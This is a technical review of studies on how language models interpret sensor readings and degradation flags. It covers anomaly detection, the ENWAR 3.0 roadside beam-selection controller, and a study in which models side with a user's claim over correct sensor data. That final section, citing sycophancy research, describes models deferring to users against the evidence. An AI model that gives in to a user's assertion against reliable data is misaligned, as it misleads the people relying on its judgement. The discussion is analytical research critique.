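The prompt with readings alone was bound to do badly, because the model cannot apply the rule without the mean and the standard deviation. The other three rows are more informative because their prompts all contain enough to apply the rule. The shortest of these did best.

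Ordinary code that applied the same rule to the same z-scores reached 89.9%. The model and the code both caught nearly every anomaly, but the published scores imply that the model raised false alarms on about 56% of the normal snapshots, compared with 22% for the code. The model only had to check whether any of 255 numbers was at least 3, and it took about 47 seconds per snapshot. Liu and colleagues got their best result, 93.6%, when the language model chose in advance which measurements mattered and a conventional neural network made the live decision. That network scored 88.3% on its own.

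*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, Prognostics and Health Management Society conference, 2025) compared raw data with descriptive statistics as input to a language model. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, received hourly data from nine sensors in simulated heating and cooling equipment and had to decide whether the latest hour was anomalous. Its F1 score was 0.84 with statistics such as the mean, median and trend, and between 0.79 and 0.81 with the raw table. A simple statistical rule scored 0.85.

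This is weaker evidence for including statistics than it appears. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 73% of the cases were anomalous, and that both the rule and the model with statistics flagged nearly all cases, normal or not. A program that always answered "anomaly" would also have had an F1 of about 0.84. The raw-data version with the lowest F1 had the highest precision, 0.75, and flagged fewer normal hours than the versions with statistics did.

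Real equipment proved harder still. *GEMMA-FD* (Muehlburger and Wotawa, 2025) tested a small version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images on data from an Austrian heat pump. Software turned each four-hour window into a text with means, minimums, maximums and trends, and added a heatmap, line plots and histograms. The model had to choose between normal operation and three kinds of fault. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, was 0.188. It scored 0.252 with prompts built from single minutes of data, and XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples, reached 0.693. The single-minute test contained no overheating cases, but its average still included a score of zero for overheating, so the two Gemma scores do not show that single minutes work better than summaries.

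In Muehlburger and Wotawa's table of errors, the model labelled 121 of the 223 normal windows as overheating and only 77 as normal. This conflicts with their explanation that many of the errors came from a bias towards "normal". Incorrect context in the prompt may have contributed to the mislabelling, since the prompt stated that all classes were equally likely when about three quarters of the windows were normal.

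Context did help in two MIT Media Lab projects on household water tanks, though neither was conclusive. In *Making Sense of Sensors*, Rico and Larson (2026) added statistics, sensor metadata and information about household water use to the prompt. The model's explanations scored higher and contained fewer hallucinations and contradictions of the data. But the year of tank data was synthetic, and three language models graded the explanations.

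The later project, Rico's *AxolRAG*, also used real sensor data. Its best system succeeded on 96.6% of tasks with synthetic data and 91.1% with real data. That system combined extra training with retrieved context, and the comparison included no model with context alone, so the effect of context without the training is unknown. The grading also favoured systems with context, because one criterion was how well the answer used it. Both projects graded explanations, and a model that explains a tank's water use well may still make poor decisions about a pump.

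### What a summary leaves the model unable to check

Any summary interprets the readings before the model gets the prompt. In the meeting room, "4% above the limit" is calculated correctly, but from a reading that has not changed for twenty minutes. Without the sensor-quality field, nothing in that sentence would suggest a problem, whereas a model given the raw list could notice the repeated values. The statistical summary is actively misleading. If the software calculates the trend by comparing the first and last readings, as Muehlburger and Wotawa did, it writes "rising" for a sensor that has been flat since 10:30.

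Z-scores have a similar weakness. They depend on a mean and a standard deviation from past data, and if that data came from summer, ordinary winter readings may look abnormal. A model that gets only the z-scores has no way to detect this error. The version that worked best for Liu and colleagues also dropped the sign. Without it, a model can raise an alarm about an unusual voltage but lacks the information to choose a remedy, because the input doesn't show whether the voltage is too high or too low.

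Errors in the metadata are just as hard for the model to detect. The example prompt in *GEMMA-FD* gives 60 samples for a four-hour window, although the heat pump logged data every minute and should have produced 240. The model has no way to find out whether three quarters of the data went missing or the software thinned it on purpose.

In the power-grid test, adding the readings, means and standard deviations to the z-scores more than doubled the length of the prompt and lowered F1 by ten points. The test used one fairly small model from 2025, and stronger models may handle the extra numbers better. Even so, running the checks on the raw data in ordinary code and passing on the reason with the flag uses fewer tokens than sending everything. "Sensor quality: suspect, same reading since 10:30" is about ten tokens longer than "suspect" alone. The model can use the reason to work out which earlier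 readings are reliable, because a frozen sensor was probably right until it froze, while a drifting one may have been wrong for weeks.

### "CO2 high" and "CO2 sensor unreliable"

In the meeting-room prompt, "CO2 high" describes the room and is a reason to ventilate, while "CO2 sensor unreliable" means the reading may be wrong and should be given less weight. Confusing the two flags is most dangerous when the reading looks fine. If an unreliable sensor reports 600 ppm, the air may be bad, but a model that treats the sensor flag as a minor extra warning could still conclude that the room is safe.

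Vague wording makes it easier to confuse a flag about the data with a reading of the environment. In a prompt about air, "quality: poor" could describe the air or the data, as could "status: warning" or "anomaly". A field name such as "sensor_quality" removes the ambiguity and adds only one token.

Most of the experiments in this section tested flags or labels about the environment or the equipment. Varol and colleagues' flags described air and comfort, and the labels in the two heating studies described machine faults. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing sensor faults, because their anomalies were false readings, but their model had to detect those readings itself and was not given a flag to respond to. None of these studies measured how a model uses a flag about a sensor.

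There is some evidence that models confuse sensor faults with real equipment faults when they have to work out the cause themselves. In one false alarm that Lee and colleagues describe, the model flagged a normal burst of airflow and attributed it to "a sensor malfunction or an operational fault". An operator should distrust the reading in the first case but act on it in the second. Lee and colleagues left distinguishing sensor drift from real equipment faults to future work.

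A flag about the room can also be wrong because the sensor behind it is faulty. Varol and colleagues' air-quality flag has only two values, and it reads "safe" whenever no reading exceeds its limits. They did not test missing or noisy readings. In a live system, a dead sensor whose gaps the software stores as NaN could produce "safe" indefinitely. A third value, "unknown", fixes this if the code that writes the flag checks the sensor's quality first. For the meeting room, the code could write "CO2 unknown, last reliable reading 793 ppm at 10:20".

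## One complete system: the ENWAR 3.0 roadside controller

ENWAR 3.0, a roadside controller built by Nazar and colleagues, uses a detector to flag bad sensors and takes those flags into account when choosing an action. The flags go to ordinary software, which can exclude a bad sensor, and into a language model's prompt. The published results show that the system works fairly well on recorded data, but not how much the language model contributes.

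### Keeping a narrow beam on a moving car

Millimetre-wave radio can carry a lot of data to a moving car, but a passing lorry or pedestrian can block it. An array of antennas makes the signal strong enough by concentrating its power in a narrow beam, which has to change as the car moves. ENWAR 3.0 assumes a 16-antenna array on the car that can form 64 beams. The best beam gives the highest received power, |fᵢᴴh|², where fᵢ describes beam i and h describes the radio path between the car and the roadside station. Trying all 64 takes too long in traffic, so the controller predicts the best beam from sensor data. It also predicts whether something will block the link in the next 1.5 seconds, and decides whether to hand the car over to a second station.

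The system grew out of three earlier projects by Nazar, Celik and colleagues. *ENWAR* (2024) used a language model to describe street scenes from camera, LiDAR and GPS data. *ENWAR 2.0* added radar, beam prediction and written justifications, and listed its reliance on high-quality sensor inputs as a limitation. The blockage predictor comes from *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion for Proactive Blockage Prediction in mmWave Vehicular Networks* (2025), where a camera alone reached an F1 score of 97.1% and adding radar raised it to 97.2%. The degradation flags are new in ENWAR 3.0.

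Nazar and colleagues tested the system on 18,667 recorded samples from a public dataset, 3,617 of them with a blocked link. They estimated the power from the two stations using a standard formula for signal loss over distance.

### One 300-millisecond cycle

A camera, a LiDAR and a radar at the roadside, and a GPS receiver in the car, each deliver a new sample every 300 milliseconds. The controller keeps the last five samples from each, which cover 1.5 seconds.

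Software first computes features for each sensor, such as blur and brightness for the camera, point density for the LiDAR, signal-to-noise ratio for the radar and the size of position jumps for the GPS. A random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, then turns the features into four yes/no flags.

A sensor then counts as degraded if more than 30% of its signal is impaired over five time steps. Elsewhere Nazar and colleagues define the percentage differently, as the share of frames with a flag. Five frames can only give multiples of 20%, so under the second definition two flagged frames out of five would exclude a sensor, and a figure such as 42.1% would have to be averaged over more frames.

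A small neural network, called the policy, takes the flags as input and chooses which prediction models to run. It learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. The beam predictor and the blockage predictor each have 15 versions, one for every combination of at least one of the four sensors (2⁴ − 1). The policy picks one version of each.

The software also describes the situation in text. It reports sensor states in phrases such as "LiDAR is occluded, camera visibility is 40%", followed by the stations' power levels and the duration of any blockage as JSON metadata. The prompt also includes the policy's choice and notes from a long-term memory, for instance that a radar-based predictor worked well in fog. In ENWAR 2.0, the text for a single scene took about 20,000 tokens, which fell to about 13,000 after the software selected the relevant parts.

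The language model, by default Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, replies with a JSON request for specific predictors. A separate program, the agent manager, runs them. If the camera is flagged, the manager skips every predictor version that needs it.

Handover follows a fixed rule. The car switches to the second station if, for at least five consecutive steps, that station's signal is stronger by a set margin, or is stronger by any amount while a blockage is predicted on the first link. In 500 test sequences, 3.5% of switches were premature, compared with 41.0% under a rule that switched immediately. The improvement comes from waiting five steps, which doesn't require a language model.

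A flag can therefore affect the result through the policy, the agent manager or the prompt. The policy or the agent manager could exclude a degraded sensor even if the flag had no effect on the language model.

### Flags trained on artificial faults

The classifier's F1 scores were 99.6% for the camera, 97.8% for LiDAR, 99.1% for radar and 99.91% for GPS. Nazar and colleagues simulated the faults in software because the recordings contained little bad weather. They blurred, overexposed or darkened camera frames, removed LiDAR points, added random noise to the radar and made the GPS position jitter. The tests included kinds of damage absent from training, such as partial blackouts and dropped frames, but these were also simulated.

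The features measure almost exactly what the software altered, which makes high scores easier to get. A camera that has slipped on its mount still takes sharp, bright pictures, and slow GPS spoofing produces no jitter, so these faults might barely change the features. A larger share of the flags would also be false on the road, where real faults are rarer than in the test.

Excluding a sensor also reduces beam accuracy, by an amount that depends on the sensor. The table lists the best predictors that remain after each flag, based on the published scores for all 15 sensor combinations. Beam accuracy is top-3 accuracy, or how often the right beam is among the predictor's first three choices.

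| Flagged sensor | Best remaining beam predictor | Accuracy | Best remaining blockage predictor | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Camera, GPS, LiDAR | 88.5% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| Camera | GPS, LiDAR, radar | 83.0% | Radar | 93.7% |
| LiDAR | Camera, GPS, radar | 84.9% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| GPS | Camera, LiDAR, radar | 88.3% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| Radar | Camera, GPS, LiDAR | 88.5% | Camera | 98.1% |

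A false flag on the camera lowers performance by about five points on each task, while a false flag on the radar or the GPS has almost no effect. A single 30% threshold for all four sensors does not account for this difference.

Nazar and colleagues do not report how well a predictor performs when it keeps using a degraded sensor, so it is unclear how much excluding the sensor helps. They trained the predictors on some blurred images and noisy radar data to make them more robust, so the predictors may already tolerate some of the degradation that causes a sensor to be excluded. They tested thresholds from 10% to 100% and got the highest reward at 30%. But the reward includes a penalty for relying on degraded sensors, so the best threshold depends partly on the size of that penalty.

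Using every sensor isn't best even when all are healthy. The four-sensor versions scored 85.8% for beams and 93.1% for blockage, and the latter is lower than radar alone. The weights may be part of the reason. The blockage predictor averages the sensors' separate predictions, and the main part of each weight comes from the sensor's own F1 score, sᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s_camera) + exp(s_GPS) + exp(s_LiDAR) + exp(s_radar))

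If the scores enter as fractions, the camera gets a weight of 28% for its F1 of 0.981, and the GPS still gets 20% for an F1 of only 0.617. A Kalman filter would give a good sensor much more weight relative to a poor one.

### Does the learned policy beat a simple rule?

Nazar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated episodes to compare the policy with a random choice and with a rule. All sensors were healthy in half of the episodes.

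| Method | Average reward | Chose the best predictors | Used degraded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| Rule-based | 1.04 | 67.1% | 38.7% |
| Learned policy | 1.25 | 86.6% | 12.9% |

The rule-based result does not match the main text's description of the rule, which is to pick the most accurate predictor among those that use only healthy sensors. Such a rule could use a degraded sensor only if all four sensors had failed, yet it did so in 38.7% of its selections. An appendix instead describes the rule as working down a fixed priority list. That would explain the 38.7% if the list made little use of the flags, but it would also mean that the learned policy was only shown to beat a poor rule.

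Other figures in the comparison are also hard to interpret. The random method cannot have used degraded sensors in 61.5% of all episodes, because half the episodes had none, so the percentages probably cover only episodes with a fault. A random choice should find the best of 225 pairs (15 × 15) about 0.4% of the time, but the random method's reported success rate is 13.2%. That rate would fit a looser count in which choosing at least one of the two predictors correctly counts as success, since 1 − (14/15)² is about 13%.

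A learned policy may not even be necessary. According to the description of its training, its only input is the four flags, which have just 16 possible combinations. Ordinary code could compare the published scores for each combination in advance and store the best pair in a table of 16 rows. That table would never choose a degraded sensor while a healthy one remained. (Another passage mentions memory as a further input, which would require a larger table.)

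The published reward formula also seems to contain an error:

reward = 0.9 × (A_beam + A_block) − 0.1 × (T_beam − T_block)

A is a predictor's performance score, reduced if the predictor relies on degraded sensors, and T is the time the predictor takes. As printed, the formula gives a higher reward for a slower blockage predictor. The second minus sign should presumably be a plus.

### Thirteen scenarios and two wrong entries

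A table of edge cases lists what the system concluded and did in 13 situations, including fog, glare, darkness, GPS jamming and the loss of up to three sensors. The scores for fog, glare and darkness seem to come from earlier results rather than new measurements in each condition. All three conditions have the same scores, 83.0% for beams and 93.7% for blockage, which are also the general scores of the two predictors that take over when the camera has a flag. Real fog can also weaken LiDAR, which the table treats as healthy.

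In one row, the camera and GPS have failed, but the recorded judgement lists LiDAR and radar as degraded and recommends using the camera and GPS. The action in the same row is correct and uses radar and LiDAR. The judgement may be a copying error, because it matches word for word the judgement for a nearby scenario in which LiDAR and radar had failed.

In another row, LiDAR and GPS have failed. The judgement is correct this time, but the action listed is to choose the beam using the camera and the failed LiDAR. This may also be an editing slip, although the row's beam accuracy, 85.6%, matches that of the camera-and-LiDAR predictor. Based on the judgement, the system should have used the camera-and-radar predictor, which scored 84.2%.

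Nazar and colleagues write that the final action matched the system's judgement in every case, but this is not true of these two rows as printed. If the entries are genuine outputs, the system failed to recognise the flag in the first row but still chose the right action, and in the second it recognised the flag correctly but failed to use it.

A third row has a milder inconsistency. With only the radar degraded, at 39.9%, the system used the camera and LiDAR to choose the beam, although the predictor that also uses GPS is almost three points more accurate. The policy chose the more accurate predictor in the designers' example explaining priming, where again only the radar is degraded.

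### Priming, and a radar degraded at 42.1%

Priming prepares the language model before deployment. The model answers a sample prompt, and people score the answer from 0 to 10 for correct decisions, well-justified choices of predictor and clear explanation. If the score is below 8.5, they add feedback or examples to the prompt and try again. Nazar and colleagues ran ten sessions of up to 20 rounds each, and the model reached 8.5 after about four prompts on average.

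Priming borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The designers write that the model internalises the reasoning and no longer needs the template. With fixed weights, though, the feedback can affect later answers only if it stays in the prompt, in stored memory or in a cached copy of the earlier conversation. Their listed speed improvements include fine-tuning, which changes or adds weights, so the model in the timing tests may also have had some training.

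In the paper's worked example, the radar is degraded at 42.1%, and the other three sensors average 25.9%, just under the 30% threshold. The policy recommends the camera, GPS and LiDAR for the beam and the camera alone for blockage. The system also predicts a long blockage and finds that the second station has a stronger signal.

The model's first answer excluded the radar, giving the 42.1% as the reason, and scored 2.4. The reviewers told the model to justify the handover, describe more of the detected objects and stop calling the same predictor twice. The second answer scored 7.3, and the third, which followed a fixed list of headings, scored 9.1. None of the feedback concerned the radar, because the model had already excluded it.

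The prompt already contained the policy's recommendation, so that first answer does not show that the model used the flag. A model could give the same answer by copying the recommendation and adding "radar excluded because it is degraded". The choice of beam predictor is even weaker evidence, because the recommended combination is also the most accurate one when the radar is healthy. Only the blockage choice should depend on the flag, because a healthy radar would add 0.3 points there.

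The answer that reviewers rated highly, at 9.1, also contains a geometry mistake. It describes the second station's beam, centred on 50.86°, as a better match for the car's direction of 52.92° than the first station's beam, centred on 51.89°, but 51.89° is closer. More importantly, 52.92° is the bearing between the car and the first station, so it gives no information about the direction of the second. The handover was still right under the fixed rule, because the second station had more power.

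### 289.7 milliseconds out of 300

The controller has to finish each cycle before the next samples arrive. In the worst case, the 3-billion-parameter model takes 222.7 milliseconds to write its request. The slowest beam predictor then takes 67.0 milliseconds, while the blockage predictor runs in parallel and finishes sooner. The total is 289.7 milliseconds, which leaves about 10 milliseconds to spare.

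The table applies the same sum to the larger models.

| Model size (parameters) | Request | Request and slowest predictor | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 222.7 ms | 289.7 ms | 2.17 s |
| 8 billion | 235.1 ms | 302.1 ms | 2.23 s |
| 32 billion | 241.2 ms | 308.2 ms | 2.45 s |
| 70 billion | 242.6 ms | 309.6 ms | 3.08 s |

Only the smallest model always meets the deadline. The 70-billion-parameter model, which had the best reasoning score, can miss it by about 10 milliseconds. Without priming, even the smallest model takes 618.8 milliseconds to handle the request, because the prompt template is longer.

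The 289.7 milliseconds exclude the classifier (3 milliseconds) and the policy (2 milliseconds), which Nazar and colleagues run in parallel with the language model. But the model cannot use a flag before the classifier produces it. It must either wait, which brings the total to about 295 milliseconds, or use flags from the previous cycle. The times were also measured on one Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor, serving a single car, and slower cycles are still possible.

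The written explanation takes at least 2.17 seconds, or about seven cycles. A car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. The explanation is therefore generated outside the control loop, and the radio link changes without waiting for it. The process that produces the explanation also updates the long-term memory, which supplies text for later prompts, so a false explanation might influence a later request.

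### What the reasoning scores leave open

The main measure of the language model is "reasoning correctness". Nazar and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of the 15 sensor combinations, 750 in all, and compared the model's answers with reference answers. They required exact matches for items such as the beam number and the handover decision, and allowed different wording in the explanations. The details follow a formula that Nazar and colleagues gave for the first ENWAR:

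correctness = ω × text similarity + (1 − ω) × F1

F1 here measures how well the facts in the answer match those in the reference. The usual value of ω is 0.25. An answer with a text similarity of 0.95 but a factual F1 of only 0.70 would score 0.76. The 87.3% is thus an average score, not the percentage of decisions that were right. Text similarity is also a weak check on flags, since "radar excluded because it is degraded" and "LiDAR excluded because it is degraded" are very similar sentences.

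The researchers added parts of the system one at a time and in combination. These are the scores with all four sensors as input.

| Version | Reasoning correctness |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.4% |
| Plain prompt with the learned policy | 78.3% |
| Plain prompt with long-term memory | 81.9% |
| Plain prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 82.2% |
| Plain prompt with priming | 82.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, memory and policy | 84.9% |
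| Priming, memory and policy | 86.0% |
| Full system, 3 billion parameters | 87.3% |
| Full system, 70 billion parameters | 89.3% |

Each row covers 50 questions, so the two-point gap between the small and large models equals one complete answer. The gains over the plain prompt are larger and more convincing, but they overlap heavily. When tested alone, the four additions gain between 8.9 and 13.1 points each, which adds up to 47, while the full system gains only 17.9. Some of the overlap may come from presentation. Priming shows the model which headings and details the reviewers want, and an answer that includes them will match the reference better even if the model treats the sensors as before.

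No version removes or reverses the flags while keeping everything else the same. The 8.9-point gain from adding the policy does not measure flag use, because the policy puts its recommended sensors into the prompt and some questions ask which sensors to use. The model can score higher by repeating the recommendation. The 12.9% figure for degraded sensors describes the policy's selections, before the language model makes any request.

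A swap test like the one for the foggy road would help, as long as the policy's recommendation stayed fixed or was absent. A harder test would mark the radar as degraded while the policy recommends a radar-based predictor. A model that still requested that predictor would be following the recommendation over the flag. Priming could encourage this, because reviewers mark down answers that depart from the policy. The test would have to record which predictor the model requests, since the agent manager is supposed to bypass the radar-based one either way.

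## When sensor numbers and a person's words disagree

In ENWAR 3.0, software writes the whole prompt, but a model in a watch, a house or a car also gets messages from people, which can contradict the sensors. Zhang and colleagues studied such conflicts, for example when a wearable's data indicate walking but the user reports sitting at a desk. On questions like this, the models nearly always gave the user's answer. The researchers call this authority inversion, because a system's designer would normally want the sensor to have priority.

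The result matters for degradation flags, but it may have occurred partly because the models could barely read the sensor data.

### Walking according to the watch, sitting according to the user

The test used four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters and 252 conflicts between sensor data and a user's claim, from four datasets. Each question had four options, and the model's first token, A, B, C or D, counted as its answer. One option matched the sensor data and was always correct, and another matched the user's claim. The models answered each question with no further information, with only the sensor data, with only the user's claim, and with both.

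The prompts for the 144 activity conflicts, which came from two of the datasets, listed 14 summary figures from motion sensors in lines such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". The prompts for the 48 smart-home conflicts contained event logs that named rooms. Those for the 60 health conflicts gave labelled measurements next to the person's normal value, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a baseline of 65. All the readings were computer-generated, even in the dataset labelled "real", and the users' claims came from templates. The paper's headline figure of 576 conflicts counts each of the 144 activity conflicts four times, once for each model.

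This table pools the four models' answers when they had both the sensor data and the claim.

| Data | Answers | Sensor's option | User's option | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (bare numbers) | 576 | 0.3% | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| Smart home (event logs) | 192 | 16.7% | 81.8% | 1.6% |
| Health (labelled values with baselines) | 240 | 34.2% | 9.2% | 56.7% |

On the activity questions, the models chose the sensor's option in 2 of 576 answers. A model that ignored both sources and guessed would have chosen it about 144 times, so the user's claims were pulling answers towards the wrong option. Zhang and colleagues write that the models followed the user in 88.8% to 100% of cases. The lowest rate in their table is 90.0%, and 88.8 appears to be the difference between that rate and the rate at which the same model followed the sensor.

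The effect weakened as the data became more readable. On the health questions, the models seldom followed the user, but they didn't use the health data well either. More than half of their answers matched neither source, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the option the sensor data supported only 5% of the time.

On the activity data, the larger Qwen3-35B never chose the sensor's option, and neither did Qwen3-4B. This is a weak test of size because Qwen3-35B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-35B did better on the smart-home logs, where it followed the sensor 37.5% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% for the other three models. The study included no frontier models because analyzing the mechanism requires access to a model's internals.

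### How numbers can fail to affect the answer

Just before a model answers, its internal state is a list of numbers (2,048 to 4,096 in these four models), which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The model also has a fixed arrow for every token it can produce, including A, B, C and D. The more closely the state points along a letter's arrow, the higher that letter scores. A normalising step cancels the state's length, so only its direction affects the scores.

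Suppose A means sitting and B means walking. The choice between them depends on how far the state points along one direction, the arrow for B minus the arrow for A. A change in the state at right angles to that direction does not affect the choice.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's state with the question alone and again with the sensor data added, then took the difference as the change the sensor data caused. They removed the part of this change that only makes the state longer or shorter, and split the rest in two. One part lies in the space defined by the arrows for the four letters, which has at most four dimensions. The other part lies in the thousands of remaining dimensions and has almost no effect on which letter the model picks. They did the same for the user's claim.

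Their first metric, the Context Integration Ratio (CIR), is the share of the change that can affect the answer:

CIR = ‖δ_answer‖ / ‖δ‖

Here δ is the change in direction, δ_answer is the part of it within the space of the four letters, and the double bars mean length. The second metric, the Authority Alignment Index (AAI), compares how strongly the two sources push:

AAI = (F_sensor − F_user) / (|F_sensor| + |F_user|)

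F_sensor is how much the sensor data raise the score of the sensor's answer relative to the user's answer, and F_user is how much the user's claim raises the score of the user's answer relative to the sensor's. The index runs from −1, where the effect of the user's claim dominates completely, to +1, where the effect of the sensor data does.

For example, suppose the sensor data change the state by 10 units, of which 0.6 lie in the space of the four letters, so the CIR is 0.06. The user's sentence also changes the state by 10 units, but 1.6 of them lie in that space, so its CIR is 0.16. If the sensor data raise "walking" relative to "sitting" by 0.2 points and the sentence raises "sitting" relative to "walking" by 1.8, the AAI is (0.2 − 1.8) / (0.2 + 1.8), or −0.8.

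These figures are close to the real ones. On the activity data, each model's average CIR was between 0.027 and 0.080 for sensor data and between 0.066 and 0.165 for claims. The average AAI was −0.805.

The paper's explanation is that numerical data barely enter the part of the state that determines the answer. This fits Llama best, because its CIR of 0.027 is no higher than a change in a random direction would produce (about 0.031 for a model of its width). The other three models had CIRs 1.4 to 2.4 times their random levels, calculated with the same formula. Their sensor readings did weakly reach the space of the four letters, but the CIR doesn't show which letter the readings favoured.

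The AAI's sign also failed to match the model's behaviour in 3 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-4B, for instance, had a negative index on the health data, even though it chose the sensor's option 55% of the time and the user's 15%. The index leaves out any preference the model had before it got either source, and any effect that appears only when the two are combined. A designer can avoid the problem by taking the share of answers that follow the sensor and subtracting the share that follow the user. This measure is simpler and also works for closed models.

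### Flipping the wrong decisions

To test the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues edited the models' internal states while they were answering. When a model had chosen wrongly, they added a vector pointing from the user's answer toward the sensor's. This corrected 80.2% of the wrong decisions. Random vectors of the same size corrected none in 802 attempts, so their true success rate is below 0.4% with 95% confidence.

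The test confirms that the researchers found the direction that decides between two answers, but it does less to explain why the sensor data had so little influence. The direction comes from the model's own vectors for the answer letters, so a push along it is bound to raise the correct letter's score, while a random push in thousands of dimensions barely changes that score. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it cannot correct a live system.

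In a second, more revealing intervention, the researchers removed the part of the user's influence that affected the answer. Accuracy on the activity data rose from 0–1.6% to 4.7–30.0%, depending on the model and dataset, while guessing would score 25%. The models still mostly failed to find the sensor's answer, which suggests that the readings had given them little usable information.

### A remedy that brings accuracy up to chance

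The proposed remedy, Geometric Authority Calibration, also changes the model's internal state, but without using the correct answer. It runs the model once with both sources and once with the question alone, then blends the two states in the layers where the user's claim has the most effect. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two of the models.

| Data | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
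|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, first dataset | 0.0% | 27.5% | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Activity, second dataset | 0.0% | 23.4% | 1.6% | 21.9% |
| Smart home | 10.4% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Health | 55.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The four results on activity data that the paper presents as a clear improvement over prompting are all within the range expected from guessing. They run from 21.9% to 27.5%, up from 0–1.6% with prompting, but guessing among four options would average 25%. The best result, 27.5%, is 22 correct answers out of 80, and guessing would average 20.

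The design of the remedy probably explains this. The run with the question alone contains neither the claim nor the sensor data, so blending it in weakens the influence of both. At the strongest setting, which produced the results above, the model answers much as it would with no information. Results from the condition with sensor data and no conflicting claim support this explanation, since turning the remedy on lowered accuracy there from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%.

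The remedy stops the user's claim from dominating, but it does not make the model use the sensor. It could still be useful if another component then supplied an answer based on the sensor data. The remedy added 40 to 56 milliseconds per answer, nearly doubling the response time, although the researchers expect that storing the question-only run would remove most of the delay.

Asking the models to reason step by step did even less for the activity questions, with accuracy between 3.7% and 12.5%.

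### Sensible distrust or unreadable data?

Sensors drift, lose calibration and trigger for no reason, so a model that sides with the person could be showing good judgement. Zhang and colleagues give two replies to this objection. First, the sensor data in their test were always correct, so a model that could use them should have done so. Second, a model that distrusted sensors in general would do so regardless of format, doubting a heart rate as much as an acceleration, but the inversion disappeared on the health data.

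The first reply doesn't settle the matter, because the models couldn't have known that the sensor was always right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, siding with the user is defensible here, because people usually know whether they are sitting down.

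This also weakens the second reply. People are much worse at sensing their own blood oxygen than at knowing whether they are walking, so a model that judged both sources sensibly would follow the user on activity and the sensor on health. The results roughly fit that pattern. The datasets differ in subject as well as format, and Zhang and colleagues call the comparison between them suggestive rather than definitive.

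A cleaner test changes only how the readings are written. When the researchers translated the sensor data into descriptions, Llama's accuracy over all four datasets rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at 15.1%. Format therefore mattered only for Llama, and both models remained below chance. Either the descriptions were still hard to use or the user's claim influenced the models regardless of format.

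The most useful evidence is the models' accuracy when nobody contradicted the sensor. The two models in the remedy test answered only 28.6% to 40.5% of those questions correctly, even with the easier health questions included. A model that cannot tell walking from sitting in the data has no sensor-based answer to keep when a person disagrees, however much it relies on sensors in general.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to separate the two explanations. They gave four small models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, and degraded each by a controlled amount. Their formula works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

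preference = weight_text × evidence_text + weight_image × evidence_image + prior

Researchers measured how much evidence each source supplied by giving the model one source at a time, then used cases where the sources conflicted to work out how much weight the model gave each one. A formula combining evidence and weight predicted most of the variation in new cases where both sources were degraded. It also showed that a model can give one source more weight and still follow the other. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text, but on photographs of real-world scenes it leaned towards the text, because the undamaged passages supplied almost three times as much evidence as the images.

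The same could be true of a wearable. Suppose the motion data alone move the log-odds by 0.1 towards walking, and the user's sentence alone moves them by 3 towards sitting. Even if the model gave the sensor five times as much weight as the user, the sensor would contribute 0.5 against the user's 3, and the model would answer "sitting". That answer would reflect how little information the model gets from the motion data, not distrust of the sensor.

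Uncertainty also makes models easier to sway in ordinary text. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user suggested a different answer after the model had chosen one. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time if it had given the same answer in all 50 earlier attempts, and 29.9% of the time if its answers had varied. Most of the seven models showed the same tendency, though not on every subject.

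### Other evidence on words against numbers

Not all models favour words over numbers. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether the next in a series of risk scores would be above 0.5. Each conflicting prompt contained 16 scores between 0 and 1, one per minute, and a written summary that pointed the other way. All the models were highly accurate when given only the correct source, so they could read the data. When the sources conflicted, the Qwen3 models consistently favoured the numbers, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B leaned more towards the text.

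A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the words every time when the numbers were raw motion features, while one of the same size gave more weight to the numbers when they were simple scores. The text in the second experiment was an anonymous summary rather than a person's claim, which may explain some of the difference. Whichever source came later in the prompt also usually had more influence. Zhang and colleagues list the sensor data before the claim when they describe their prompts. If the prompts always kept that order, it may have given the user's claim more influence.

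Models do not always follow the user. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, describes a bias towards the user when their statement conflicts with text retrieved from a database. But Shapira and colleagues found that when the user and an outside source that appeared trustworthy backed different wrong answers, four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic more often agreed with the source. It also made little difference whether the user would see the answer, so a tendency to please users is unlikely to be the main cause of models following them. The wearable study's results for Llama 3.1 8B support this, since the model had no chat training that could have taught it to please users and still followed them at least 90% of the time on activity data.

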